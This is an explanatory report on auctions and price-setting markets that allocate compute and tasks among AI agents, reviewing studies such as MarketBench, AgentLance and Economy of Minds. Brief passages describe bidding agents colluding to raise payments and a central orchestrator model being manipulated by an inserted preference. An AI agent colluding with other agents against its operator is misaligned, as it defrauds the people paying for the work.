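If prices adjust too slowly, an exchange could collect everyone's preferences and calculate the prices directly. The difficulty depends on the preferences. Computer scientists usually study Fisher markets, in which buyers arrive with fixed budgets and care only about the goods. They have fast methods for several kinds of preferences, including those where each good has a constant value per unit and those where the goods are substitutes. Another fast method works for markets with a small, fixed number of goods, if each buyer's total value is the sum of the values they get from each good. That method might work for an exchange that sells only processor time, memory, storage and bandwidth.

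With many goods, a small change in how agents value them makes the problem hard. Suppose each agent values the first few units of a good more than later ones, and its total value is the sum of its values for each good. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* that finding prices that clear every good to within about 9% of its supply is then PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class.

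Their proof builds a market that works like an electronic circuit. A good's price represents 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low, and pairs of buyers act as logic gates. One pair, for example, makes the price of one good low whenever the price of another is high. Any set of prices that roughly clears the market then solves the circuit. A second paper, *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026), extends the result to errors of up to 11%, even if all buyers have equal budgets and each good has a constant value per unit up to a cap.

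A planner who wants such prices faces the same difficulty as an exchange. This difficulty is a worst case, and markets for AI agents may look nothing like circuits. The same paper cites a fast method that clears the market exactly if every buyer accepts a bundle at least half as good as the best it could afford. It is an open question whether buyers can be guaranteed nearly the best bundle, and Deligkas and colleagues tie this question to an unproven conjecture in complexity theory. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conjecture to show that approximate prices are hard to find when buyers have equal incomes and each wants only one item in total.

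Economists also study markets for chores, which are tasks that agents do for payment but would rather avoid. In the standard model, each agent has to earn a fixed amount. If a single agent has to earn $10 and a whole chore pays $12, the agent does five-sixths of it and stops. The usual rule raises the pay because some work is left over, but at $15 the agent does only two-thirds. *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores* (2025) proves that in some of these markets, if total pay starts too high, this rule moves away from the clearing price whatever step sizes the exchange chooses. AI agents that aim to earn as much as possible, rather than reach a target, would not have this particular problem. Calculating the clearing prices directly is also difficult. According to *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (2026), doing so for even the simplest chore markets is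 as hard as any problem in CLS, a smaller class than PPAD that also has no known fast general method.

### Random bidders and language models

Traders can sometimes find good prices with almost no intelligence. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced the people in a double auction with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that buyers couldn't bid more than the good was worth to them and sellers couldn't ask for less than their cost. These markets came close to 100% efficiency, meaning the traders captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. The restriction prevents loss-making trades and favours the traders with the most to gain from trading. For example, a buyer who values the good highly draws from a wider range of bids and is more likely to outbid the others.

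Gode and Sunder's result depends on repeated draws. Traders who had not yet made a deal could keep drawing new random offers, so one bad draw did them little harm. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that without repeated draws, the budget rule is no longer enough for an efficient outcome, although the continuous double auction still does better than other ways of trading in sequence. Learning then helps a great deal, whereas with repeated draws it slightly lowers efficiency. Gode and Sunder's result is therefore good evidence that market rules can replace some of the traders' intelligence, but only if the rules give traders many chances to make an offer.

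AI agents that reason about their bids can do much worse than random bidders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own limit price. The market would clear at $2.00 with six trades. Each experiment had five rounds, and in each round the agents shared up to 300 turns to make offers.

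None of the three tested models converged fully. Markets of GPT-5.4 agents averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round and captured between 36% and 67% of the possible gains. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, capturing 79% in the first round and 91% in the fifth. Even then, its prices were spread about three times as widely around the clearing price as those of Smith's human traders. Gemini 3.1 Pro captured 83% in the first round and less in every later one.

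The main cause was haggling. Most agents improved on the best offer by a single cent, which preserved as much of their profit as possible, and many rounds ended before the buyers' and sellers' prices met. Gemini agents accepted a gap of about 50 cents to get a deal, while GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap had closed. Struski and colleagues point out that more turns might have allowed more trades, but a slow market is still inefficient while prices adjust. The agents' instructions were to maximise profit, with no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of missing a deal. An operator could change those instructions, require larger price steps, or post a single price to prevent haggling.

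### Bidding, clearing and acting

The total time depends on how long agents take to compute a bid, how long the exchange takes to clear the market, and how long agents take to act on the result. In the worked example, the exchange does very little work in each round, only adding three numbers and updating a price. But it needs seven rounds of bids, so a one-second delay in bidding each round adds seven seconds to the total.

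A simple bidding program can decide in milliseconds. The rule that Rezazadeh and colleagues used took a median of 2 milliseconds per decision, so seven rounds would take 14 milliseconds plus messaging time. Language models are far slower. Even light models need hundreds of milliseconds, according to the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026). *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several language-model agents debate each trade. The paper reports a median of more than 240 seconds per decision in the system's fastest configuration, compared with a typical time of less than 0.1 seconds for conventional algorithmic trading. At four minutes per bid, seven rounds would take 28 minutes.

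Engineers can remove some of this delay. The trading system in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) cut the time for looking up past cases from about 3.1 seconds to 0.006 seconds by comparing numerical market indicators instead of text. Keeping the language model out of the bidding loop saves more time. In the worked example, each agent could think once about how much it needs capacity and give its w to a small program, which would respond to every price immediately. Fast trading systems already use simple rules for immediate decisions and leave slower analysis to language models. The agents could also send their w's straight to the exchange, which would divide 60 by 12 and need no rounds. Both methods work only if the agent can describe its needs in advance, which is harder when it wants particular combinations of goods.

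Slow responses can also make a stable market unstable. Suppose the exchange in the worked example updates its price every round, but the demands it receives are responses to older prices. If they are one round late, the limit on the step size falls from 0.83 to 0.42. If they are three rounds late, it falls to about 0.19, and the step size of 0.2 that worked before now makes the price swing more and more widely. If an exchange changed its price every second, the responses of an agent like TradingAgents would be about 240 rounds late, so the exchange would have to make its steps tiny or wait for the responses.

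Acting on a price can take even longer. An agent that has started an hour-long job on a processor often can't give the processor back without losing its work. If such jobs start at evenly spaced times, only about one in sixty agents finishes a job in any minute and can decide not to start another. If the price keeps rising until demand falls, it will go too high, because most of the agents that would respond are still running jobs. The exchange can instead sell capacity for a future hour and fix the price before the hour begins, so agents decide before they have work to lose.

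## Auctions that assign tasks to AI agents

A single hourly price works for processor time because one hour on a processor is much like another. Tasks vary more, even within the same program, where one bug can take a minute to fix and another a week, and an agent that fixes one easily may fail at the other. An operator can instead auction each task separately and let each agent bid a price based on how well the task suits it.

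### Computational markets before language models

Computer scientists proposed assigning tasks by auction long before language models existed. In 1980 Reid Smith published Contract Net, a protocol in which a computer announces a task to others on its network, those with spare capacity reply with bids, and the first computer picks a winner. The bids described how suitable each computer was, and no money changed hands. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed adding money in 1988. In their "agoric open systems", named after the Greek marketplace, programs would own processor time and storage and charge one another for using them. Spawn, a system that Carl Waldspurger and colleagues described in 1992, auctioned idle time on a network of workstations to programs with budgets. A year later, Michael Wellman's market-oriented programming used markets to solve planning problems, such as how to move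 cargo through a transport network. Programs traded with one another until prices reached equilibrium, and their trades gave the solution.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) point out in *MarketBench* that these older markets work when agents can estimate their own costs accurately. A program bidding for ten minutes of processor time is buying a roughly known quantity, but a language model bidding to fix a bug has to predict whether it can fix the bug at all.

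### First-price and second-price auctions

Suppose a company wants a bug fixed, and the job would cost agent A $3 in computing, agent B $5 and agent C $8. The company holds a procurement auction, in which each agent bids a price and the lowest bid wins. The winner receives its own bid under first-price rules, or the lowest losing bid under second-price (Vickrey) rules. If all three agents bid their costs, agent A wins and receives $5 under second-price rules. In an auction that sells something, the highest bid wins, and the winner pays either its own bid or the highest losing bid.

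In a second-price auction, an agent can't do better than bid its true cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is then paid. Suppose a job costs agent A $3 and agent B $5, and both bid those amounts. A wins and receives $5. If A bid $4 instead, it would still win and receive $5. If it bid $6, it would lose the job to B and give up a profit of $2. B can't gain by bidding $2 either, since it would win and receive $3 for a job that costs it $5. Bidding true cost is best whatever the others bid, so no agent needs to guess its rivals' bids.

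In a first-price auction, agent A makes no profit if it bids its cost of $3, so it will bid more while trying to stay just below agent B's bid. Economists call this bid shading. Guessing rivals' bids adds to the coordination overhead, and a wrong guess can give the job to the wrong agent.

Language models seem to do better under rules that reward honesty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested them in matching markets with five agents on each side. The results came closer to what the designer intended when the rules were strategy-proof, so that no agent could gain by misreporting its preferences.

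Second-price auctions also have drawbacks, and *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) mentions two. First, bidders have to trust the auctioneer. If the bids are secret, a dishonest company could tell agent A that the next bid was $3.10 and keep the difference. Second, bidders can collude. Agents A and B could agree that B will ask for $9, so that A receives agent C's $8. B can't profitably break the deal, because A is still bidding $3. Under first-price rules, A would have to ask for nearly $8 to get the same payment, and B could then undercut it.

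### How much value first-price auctions lose

Trivedi and colleagues study auctions in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. The right to answer is worth the expected reward minus the cost of answering.

Shading doesn't change who wins if every agent shades in the same way. Suppose two agents each value a prompt at an amount drawn uniformly between $0 and $10, and one of them always bids half its value. Its bids are spread evenly between $0 and $5, so the other agent wins with probability b/5 if it bids b. If that other agent values the prompt at v, its expected profit is (v − b) × b/5, which is highest when b = v/2. Each agent therefore does best by bidding half its value when the other does the same, and the prompt still goes to the agent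 that values it more.

When agents differ, a prompt can go to an agent that values it less than another bidder does. Suppose a strong agent values each prompt at $10. Its only rival bids $4 nine times out of ten and $6 the tenth time, when the rival values the prompt at $9. If the strong agent bids just over $6, it always wins and earns almost $4. If it bids just over $4, it wins 90% of the time and earns about $5.40 on average. It therefore makes the lower bid and loses one prompt in ten to the rival.

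The price of anarchy is the lowest possible ratio between the value that strategic bidders produce in equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing its strategy, and the best achievable value. Earlier work proved that this ratio is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for first-price auctions of a single item. If the bidders' values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%. Trivedi and colleagues proved that the higher guarantee still holds approximately when the values are nearly independent once everyone has seen the prompt.

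They also proved that the guarantee improves when agents compete closely. Suppose at least two agents always value the prompt at half the average top value or more. Neither will let the other win for less, so the winning bid secures that half. The auction also secures at least 63% of the other half, for a total of about 82%. If competition sometimes fails, improving the guarantee takes more competitors. For example, if several agents reach 90% of the average top value on 90% of prompts, the guarantee stays at 63% with two such agents but rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen.

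In a simulation with 110 open models and prompts from a dataset of more than 30,000, most of the loss disappeared. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, and 98.8% when the researchers looked for an especially bad equilibrium. Sending every prompt to the best single model achieved 78.1%. Sorting the prompts into 20 groups and sending each group to its best model achieved 89.4%. The models, such as Qwen-1.5 and Mistral-7B, are several generations old.

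Small markets lost more value when they had only one strong bidder. In a market of one good general model and three weaker ones, the winner bid 29% below its value on average, and the market lost 5.1% of the possible value. Replacing one of the weak models with a second general model reduced the loss to 0.8%. A platform can create this competition by entering its own model in the auction. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) found that auctions in which agents resell work to one another also collapsed without competition.

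All these guarantees assume that bidders maximise profit. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies automated bidders that instead maximise the value of what they win. The guarantee drops to 50% if all bidders do this, and to about 46% if they compete with profit-maximisers. An AI agent told to win as much work as its budget allows would resemble such a bidder, so an operator who wants an efficient first-price auction should tell its agents to maximise profit.

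The 99.2% also depends on what the simulated bidders knew. The researchers gave each bidder an estimate of its chance of answering the prompt correctly, based on its results on the 16 most similar prompts, and treated these estimates as the true values. A router that had every model's estimates would have scored 100% by definition. Outside a simulation, agents usually have to estimate their own chances.

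### Bidding when success is uncertain

Fradkin and Krishnan use a simple model to show how much could be gained if agents knew which tasks they could solve. Suppose a finished task is worth $10. A cheap agent solves 60% of tasks at $1 per attempt, an expensive one solves 90% at $4, and their successes are independent. Always using either agent alone yields an average net value of $5 per task (for the cheap agent, 0.6 × $10 − $1), while running both at once yields $4.60. If each agent knows in advance whether it can solve the task and bids only when it can, the cheap agent takes 60% of the tasks and the expensive one takes most of the rest, which raises the average to $7.56.

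The comparison leaves out a simpler option. If a test can check the result, the operator can try the cheap agent first and call the expensive one only after a failure. With the same numbers, this yields $7.00 without requiring any agent to assess its own abilities. Accurate self-assessment adds the remaining 56 cents, and it is worth more if failures are hard to detect or cause damage.

An agent that is unsure of success has to include the risk of failure in its bid. Suppose it receives its bid b if it succeeds, pays a penalty if it fails, and pays for its computing either way. If it succeeds with probability p, its expected profit is

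p × b − (1 − p) × penalty − cost.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even bid:

b = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

With a cost of $0.10 and a penalty of $2, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 63% has to ask for about $1.33 to break even. An agent that estimates 80% can ask for $0.63, and one that estimates 93% can ask for only $0.26. If all three really have an 80% chance, the overconfident agent bids lowest and wins. If it then receives only $0.26, it loses about $0.29 per task on average.

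A second-price rule doesn't fix this, because it gives an agent a reason to bid what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. The winner would receive the next-lowest bid, $0.63, and break even, but if a second agent is equally overconfident, the payment falls back to $0.26. An independent owner who loses money this way will eventually correct the agent or go out of business. A company that owns all the agents bears the losses itself, so it has to assign future work based on each agent's past results.

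### What MarketBench measured

MarketBench tests whether language models can predict their own performance well enough to make such bids. Fradkin and Krishnan used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, with tests that check each solution. They asked six models from the second half of 2025 to estimate, for each task, their chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would use. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, and providers charge for them.

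| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
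| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini's average estimate was 30 percentage points higher. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities did not closely match their actual success rates. Fradkin and Krishnan scored each estimate by its squared distance from the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Of the six models, only the two Claude models scored better than they would have by giving their overall success rate as the estimate for every task.

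Every model underestimated its token use, GPT-5.2-pro by a third and Gemini by a factor of 31. At these prices, though, misjudging the chance of success changes bids more. In the example above, an agent with an 80% chance of success would bid $0.63 if its estimates were accurate. It bids $0.51 if it underestimates its computing cost tenfold, and $0.26 if it puts its chance of success at 93%. On long tasks that cost many dollars to attempt, errors in estimating token use would matter much more.

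Some of the error may come from how the models were asked. In the test runs, they could use an interactive shell, run tests and revise their work several times, but this information is not in the printed question. A model that expected to write one answer without testing it could reasonably forecast a lower chance of success and far fewer tokens. That would help explain the GPT models' underconfidence, but it makes Gemini's overconfidence harder to explain.

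Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated break-even bids from these estimates and simulated auctions in which each model bid alone against a random maximum price between $0 and $1. If the bid was below the maximum, the model got the task and received the maximum price if it succeeded. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. Gemini also earned the most, about $0.30 per task, compared with $0.39 if it had known which tasks it could solve. GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent per task out of a possible $0.39. Overconfidence cost Gemini little here because it had no rivals whose low bids could reduce its pay.

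Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether the models would bid better if they knew their own record. They told each model how it had done on the other tasks and how far off its estimates had been. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%. But the estimates still scored slightly worse than using each model's overall success rate for every task, and the average auction profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082. The record corrected the models' general confidence but did little to help them predict which tasks they would fail. An operator can make that general correction without asking the agents anything, so it needs their bids only for what they know about the particular task, which was little in this case.

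### Markets compared with one model and an orchestrator

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live test on 50 of the tasks. Each of the six models submitted an asking price and its estimated chance of success, and the system combined these with running costs and a penalty for failure to produce a score. The best-scoring model attempted the task, and if it failed, a different model could make a second attempt. The operator paid all the computing costs, so no model risked its own money. In the comparison run, GPT-5.2 made both attempts.

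| System | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |
| Market, repeated under the same conditions | 23 |
| Orchestrator (GPT-5.2-pro) choosing among the same six models | 27 |
| Market in which models knew their past record | 28 |

In its first run, the market solved five more tasks than GPT-5.2, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The market also used a third more tokens, partly because several models had to read each task before bidding. When Fradkin and Krishnan repeated the run with the same settings, the market solved six fewer tasks and did worse than both the orchestrator and GPT-5.2 alone. The drop came mainly from Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more tasks and often failed them.

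With 50 tasks, a six-task gap between identical runs isn't surprising. If every task were a coin flip, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of five tasks. Detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points between two systems would take nearly 400 tasks per system. The results therefore don't show whether the market or the orchestrator is better at assigning tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan think the market's first-run advantage came mainly from access to different models, which the orchestrator also had.

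Better tools made a larger difference than any method of assigning tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same 50 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, but only 24 when it had to submit each patch untested. In another set-up, with more time and different tools, it solved 35 but used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the market's first run. Because that set-up uses so many tokens, it matters a great deal which tasks are given to it, and an auction is one way to decide.

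Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports a smaller test that Krishnan ran on 15 tasks he had written himself, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. One strong model working alone scored 7.2 out of 10 on average and cost $1.69. A market of three models, including GPT-5.2 and a Claude Opus model, also scored 7.2 and cost $1.34. A hub, or orchestrator, split each task among three workers, criticised the combined answer and revised it. It scored 6.7 and cost $5.33, about four times as much as the market.

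The market did best on reasoning, scoring 7.1, compared with 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the hub. Much of this lead came from one probability problem, which only the market runs solved. Krishnan attributes the advantage to retries, since another model could try again after a wrong answer. A single model or an orchestrator could also check its answers and retry, so the result is weak evidence that bidding itself helps.

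On coding, the single model won two of the five tasks and tied for a third, while the hub and the market won one each. Krishnan attributes this to most of the tasks needing one model to keep track of the whole design. The task the hub won divided neatly into separate parts. If the overall scores are plain averages, the single model beat the market by about a point across the ten coding and synthesis tasks, and the hub roughly matched the market. In that case, the market matched the single model overall only because of the five reasoning tasks.

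In four of the market's 15 coding runs, no agent took the job. An orchestrator can assign such a task, but a market has to make it more attractive. *Diagon* (2026), a testbed for markets of AI agents, puts tasks without bids into a pool where the reward rises until an agent accepts. This resembles how prices adjust on an exchange, except that each task has its own price. Agents bid with a price and a written proposal, and after delivery the buyer decides how much of the bid to pay, from half to the full amount.

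### Using plans and track records

If agents are bad at judging their own chances of success, an auction can rely on other evidence. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents submit short plans as bids. They used four models from Qwen3, an open family from 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model was nearly as good as the largest on tasks that take a person a few seconds, but it solved only about a fifth as many as the largest on tasks that take up to an hour.

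The system estimates an agent's cost from the length of its plan and its price per token. All four agents score the plan from 0 to 5, and the system estimates the plan's value by combining these scores with a measure of how unpredictable its text is. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Cheaper agents can then look at winning and losing plans for similar past tasks and submit a better plan.

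The auction solved 67.3% of the search tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest agent alone, and 61.1% of the coding tasks, compared with 58.4%. It used the largest agent about half as often. The average price per token fell by 42% on search and 25% on coding, although the total bill also depends on how many tokens the chosen agents use. The auction accounted for less than 1% of the computing cost. None of four existing routers beat the largest agent's overall accuracy in either category. Most of the accuracy gain remained when agents couldn't revise their plans, so the plans seem to be a better guide for choosing an agent than the task description alone.

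Fradkin and Krishnan don't consider this a true market, because the agents never put a price on their own chance of success. The agents also earn and pay nothing, and the operator sets the scoring weights using earlier tasks. The system is closer to an orchestrator that collects proposals before choosing. It still uses each agent's plan for the task, which only that agent can supply, and the agents don't need to know how likely their plans are to work.

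An auction can also correct agents' self-reported chances of success before choosing a winner. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) assigns tasks by cost and calibrated confidence instead of the raw figure an agent gives. On five benchmarks, its auction was more accurate than a single model, a router, and a cascade, which calls models one after another. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, which simulates a gig economy of language-model agents, lists accurate self-assessment as one of three abilities of successful agents.

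Repeated auctions make it easier to correct bids, because agents build up a record. In *Markets Not Planners*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a labour market called AgentLance, in which agents bid using their private costs and their own strategy notes. An allocator picks the winners from the bids and the agents' public reputations. Payments follow a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which extends the second-price idea by basing each agent's payment on the other agents' bids. In tests on mathematics, coding, factual questions and multi-step tasks, AgentLance beat single models, central orchestrators and other markets. It also moved work to cheaper agents when Liu and colleagues gave cost more weight. An earlier poster by most of the same researchers, *Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions*, had reported an advantage over a central planner, but only in simulation.

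Liu and colleagues also found that central orchestrators are easy to manipulate. When a language model assigned all the tasks, inserting a single preference nearly doubled the favoured agent's share. AgentLance also relies on an allocator, which false reputations could mislead. But an agent that wants more work in AgentLance has to offer a better price or build a better record, and both are easier to check than an orchestrator's reasons.

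AgentLance's agents still misjudged their own costs and often bid badly. The market performed even better when Liu and colleagues corrected these errors in controlled experiments. MarketBench had found the same weakness four months earlier, and in both studies it limited how well the auction worked.

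## Chains of auctions that organise multi-step work

An auction can assign a task to an agent, but someone first has to divide the work into tasks and decide their order. To fix a bug, one agent may have to find the fault, another write the change and a third test it, and nobody knows at the start how many attempts that will take. A chain of auctions can settle the order as the work goes on. An agent buys the unfinished task, works on it and sells the result to the highest bidder, which does the same. The agent that finishes the task collects the customer's reward.

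### A chain of three agents

Suppose a customer offers $1.00 for a finished answer and auctions the right to start on it. Agent A buys that right for $0.30 and sells its work to agent B for $0.55. B sells to agent C for $0.80, and C finishes the answer. Each agent spends $0.05 on computing.

| Agent | Pays | Spends on computing | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.55 | $0.20 |
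| B | $0.55 | $0.05 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| C | $0.80 | $0.05 | $1.00 | $0.15 |

The customer gets $0.30 back from A, so it pays a net $0.70 for the answer. That covers $0.15 of computing and $0.55 of profit.

Nobody planned this order. B buys A's work because it expects to sell an improved version for more, and A only needs to know what its own work will sell for. If a new agent D could turn A's work into something that sells for $0.90, D could pay A up to $0.85. B can't pay more than $0.75, so D would outbid B and take its place.

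The payments also help with credit assignment, which in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards) means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for the final result. Only C receives the reward, but part of it reaches B and A through the sale prices. If agents learn prices only from experience, a change in the reward takes several tasks to reach the start of the chain. For example, if the customer raises the reward to $2.00, C finds out at the end of the first task and bids more on the second. B then bids more on the third, so A doesn't get a share of the increase until then. In a chain of twenty agents, the first agent would wait until the twentieth task.

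Suppose no other agent can do C's job. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and the buyer can push the price down. C wins with any bid, so it offers $0.01 and makes $0.94. B paid $0.55 for work it expected to sell for $0.80, and loses $0.59. After that, B can't make a profit even if it gets A's work for nothing, because its own work costs $0.05 and sells for $0.01. B stops bidding, so A has no buyer and C soon has nothing to buy. The chain shuts down, although the reward still exceeds the total cost of the work by $0.85.

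C would do better in the long run by paying B enough to cover both suppliers' costs, but it has to look beyond the current sale to see that. A rival solves the problem even if C lacks this foresight. If another agent could do C's job for $0.10, it could pay up to $0.90, and C would have to bid about that much to be sure of winning.

### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

The computer scientist John Holland proposed such payments in 1985 and called the scheme the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets of water toward a fire. Simple rules inside a program bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the previous winner.

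Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, built a similar economy of small programs, called the Hayek machine. Its prices came to approximate the reward that would follow if a given program acted, and the program with the highest such price acted next. A new program could enter only if it was expected to do better than its direct competitors.

Holland's systems had never learned to chain rules together on interesting problems. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, attribute this failure to unclear ownership. Many of Holland's rules could act at once, and those active when a reward arrived usually shared it. A rule could therefore make money by being active at the right moment, even if it did harm.

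The Hayek machine avoids this by auctioning the whole problem to one agent at a time. Only the owner may act on the problem, sell it or collect a reward from it. Trades are voluntary, because an owner can keep the problem by outbidding everyone else and paying itself. Whatever one agent pays, another receives. An agent bids its estimate of the value of the state it could reach, or all its money if it has less. Rich agents create altered copies of themselves and give them starting capital in return for a share of their profits. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital.

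Starting from random code, the Hayek machine learned to copy a tower of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time between three stacks. It solved almost all random problems with towers 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed eight blocks at most. A neural network reached eight only with a hand-written counter of correctly placed blocks, which some of the Hayek runs also had. The machine also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

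Baum and Durdanovic tested the rules by breaking them. When they picked the winner by lottery, so that a higher bid only improved an agent's odds of winning, the machine never got past six blocks. When they let agents create money, the agents exploited that instead of solving the problems. When money drained out of the economy too fast, the only agents left were more or less random.

Prices also have to rise along the chain, as they do from $0.30 to $0.80 in the example, because an agent that usually sells for less than it paid goes broke. This limits what such an economy can learn. A programmer writing rules by hand might give an urgent rule a high bid even if lower-bidding rules have to follow it. The program would be correct, but its rules couldn't survive in the market. Baum and Durdanovic explain that this is why the first Hayek machine could solve large block problems only with extra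 rewards for partial progress.

### Why the proof needs clones

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) proved that agents bidding for their own profit can settle on the best possible sequence of actions, which none of this earlier work had done. The proof relies on second-price auctions and on duplicates of every agent.

The starting point is the Q-value, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. An agent's Q-value in a given state is the total expected reward if that agent acts now and the best agent acts at every later step. If all agents bid their Q-values, the highest bidder is always the best one to act next, and the chain earns as much as possible.

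A selfish agent still needs a reason to bid the Q-value. In a single auction, second-price rules give it one. In a chain, though, a task is worth the immediate reward plus whatever the next buyer will pay, so its value depends on other agents' bids. Chang and colleagues therefore get a weaker result than for a single auction. Bidding the Q-value is an equilibrium, but it isn't necessarily an agent's best choice if the others bid something else.

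Second-price rules also create a gap between what the buyer bids and what it pays. Suppose C values B's work at $0.95, which is the reward minus C's computing cost, and the next-highest bid is $0.75. C wins and pays $0.75, and there are two ways to pay B:

- **B receives C's bid of $0.95.** Somebody has to supply the missing $0.20. C could also bid $5 and still pay only $0.75, so B would get $5 for work worth $0.95. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.
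- **B receives the $0.75 that C pays.** No money is missing, but B now earns $0.20 less than its work is worth. It will bid less for A's work in turn, and the shortfall can grow along the chain.

Cloning every agent closes the gap. C's clone also bids $0.95, so C pays $0.95 and B receives the same amount.

Clones also discourage careless bidding. Suppose one agent values a task at $1 and another at $2, but the first bids $100 and the second bids nothing. The first agent wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by bidding over $100, and would then pay $100. Neither gains by changing its bid, so the agent that values the task less keeps doing it. With clones in the auction, an agent that overbids is more likely to pay more than the task is worth to it and learn to stop.

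Chang and colleagues tested this with small neural networks that learned to bid. One test was a row of six positions with a reward at the right end. Without clones, bids fell almost to zero whenever sellers received exactly what buyers paid. When sellers received the highest bid instead, the agent that moved left outbid the agent that moved right, even with clones. The route took the least practice to learn in the market that had clones and gave sellers the second-highest bid. In a two-room maze, this kind of market also adapted faster than a single central learner when the reward moved from one goal to another.

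These problems are very small. The theorem proves that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents learning from experience will reach it, and this limitation matters more for larger problems.

### Language-model agents that go bankrupt

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, revived the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents in a given economy use the same model and differ only in their prompts, which tell each agent when to wake up and what to do. At each step, the agents that wake up enter a first-price auction. If the winner bids b and its action earns a reward r, the system updates two accounts:

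winner's wealth = old wealth − b + r

previous winner's wealth = old wealth + b

The first winner has no predecessor and pays the house.

The first time an agent wakes up, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid and never changes it. This guarantees that the new agent wins that auction and gets at least one chance to prove itself. Qi and colleagues also tried bids chosen by the language model, equal bids for all agents, and bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. Fixed bids also avoid relying on the agents' poor judgement of their own abilities.

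Agents pay rent from time to time, and the system removes any that run out of money. It replaces them with altered copies of the richest agents and corrected versions of failed ones. Prices can therefore adjust by trial and error, as on an exchange, even though no agent ever changes its bid. Suppose acting in a certain state is worth $0.80 and the current winner bids $0.60. The winner earns $0.20 each time, so it grows rich and the system copies it. If newcomers bid $0.02 more than their rivals, the copy bids $0.62 and takes over the work. After ten such generations the bid reaches $0.80, and the next newcomer, bidding $0.82, loses money.

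Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up at most one such increase below what the best agent's action is worth. The proof assumes that good newcomers keep appearing and that the average payoff in a given situation stays the same. The second assumption is doubtful in practice, because an agent's payoff depends on what later agents bid, and the system keeps replacing those agents.

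They tested the economy in five areas. In most of them, each agent could do only part of the job, for example because it had a single tool or could write only short answers.

| Test | Economy of agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), % correct | Mean 43.9, best run 57.0 | One agent: 51.9 |
| Financial research, % correct | Mean 52.5, best run 65.0 | One agent: 45.0 |
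| Open-ended science, % correct | Mean 8.5, best run 20.0 | Agents that improve by sharing experience: mean 1.8, best run 5.0 |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | One agent: 43.1 |
| Moving data between clouds, cost (lower is better) | Mean 673, best run 657 | Evolutionary coding agent: 930 |

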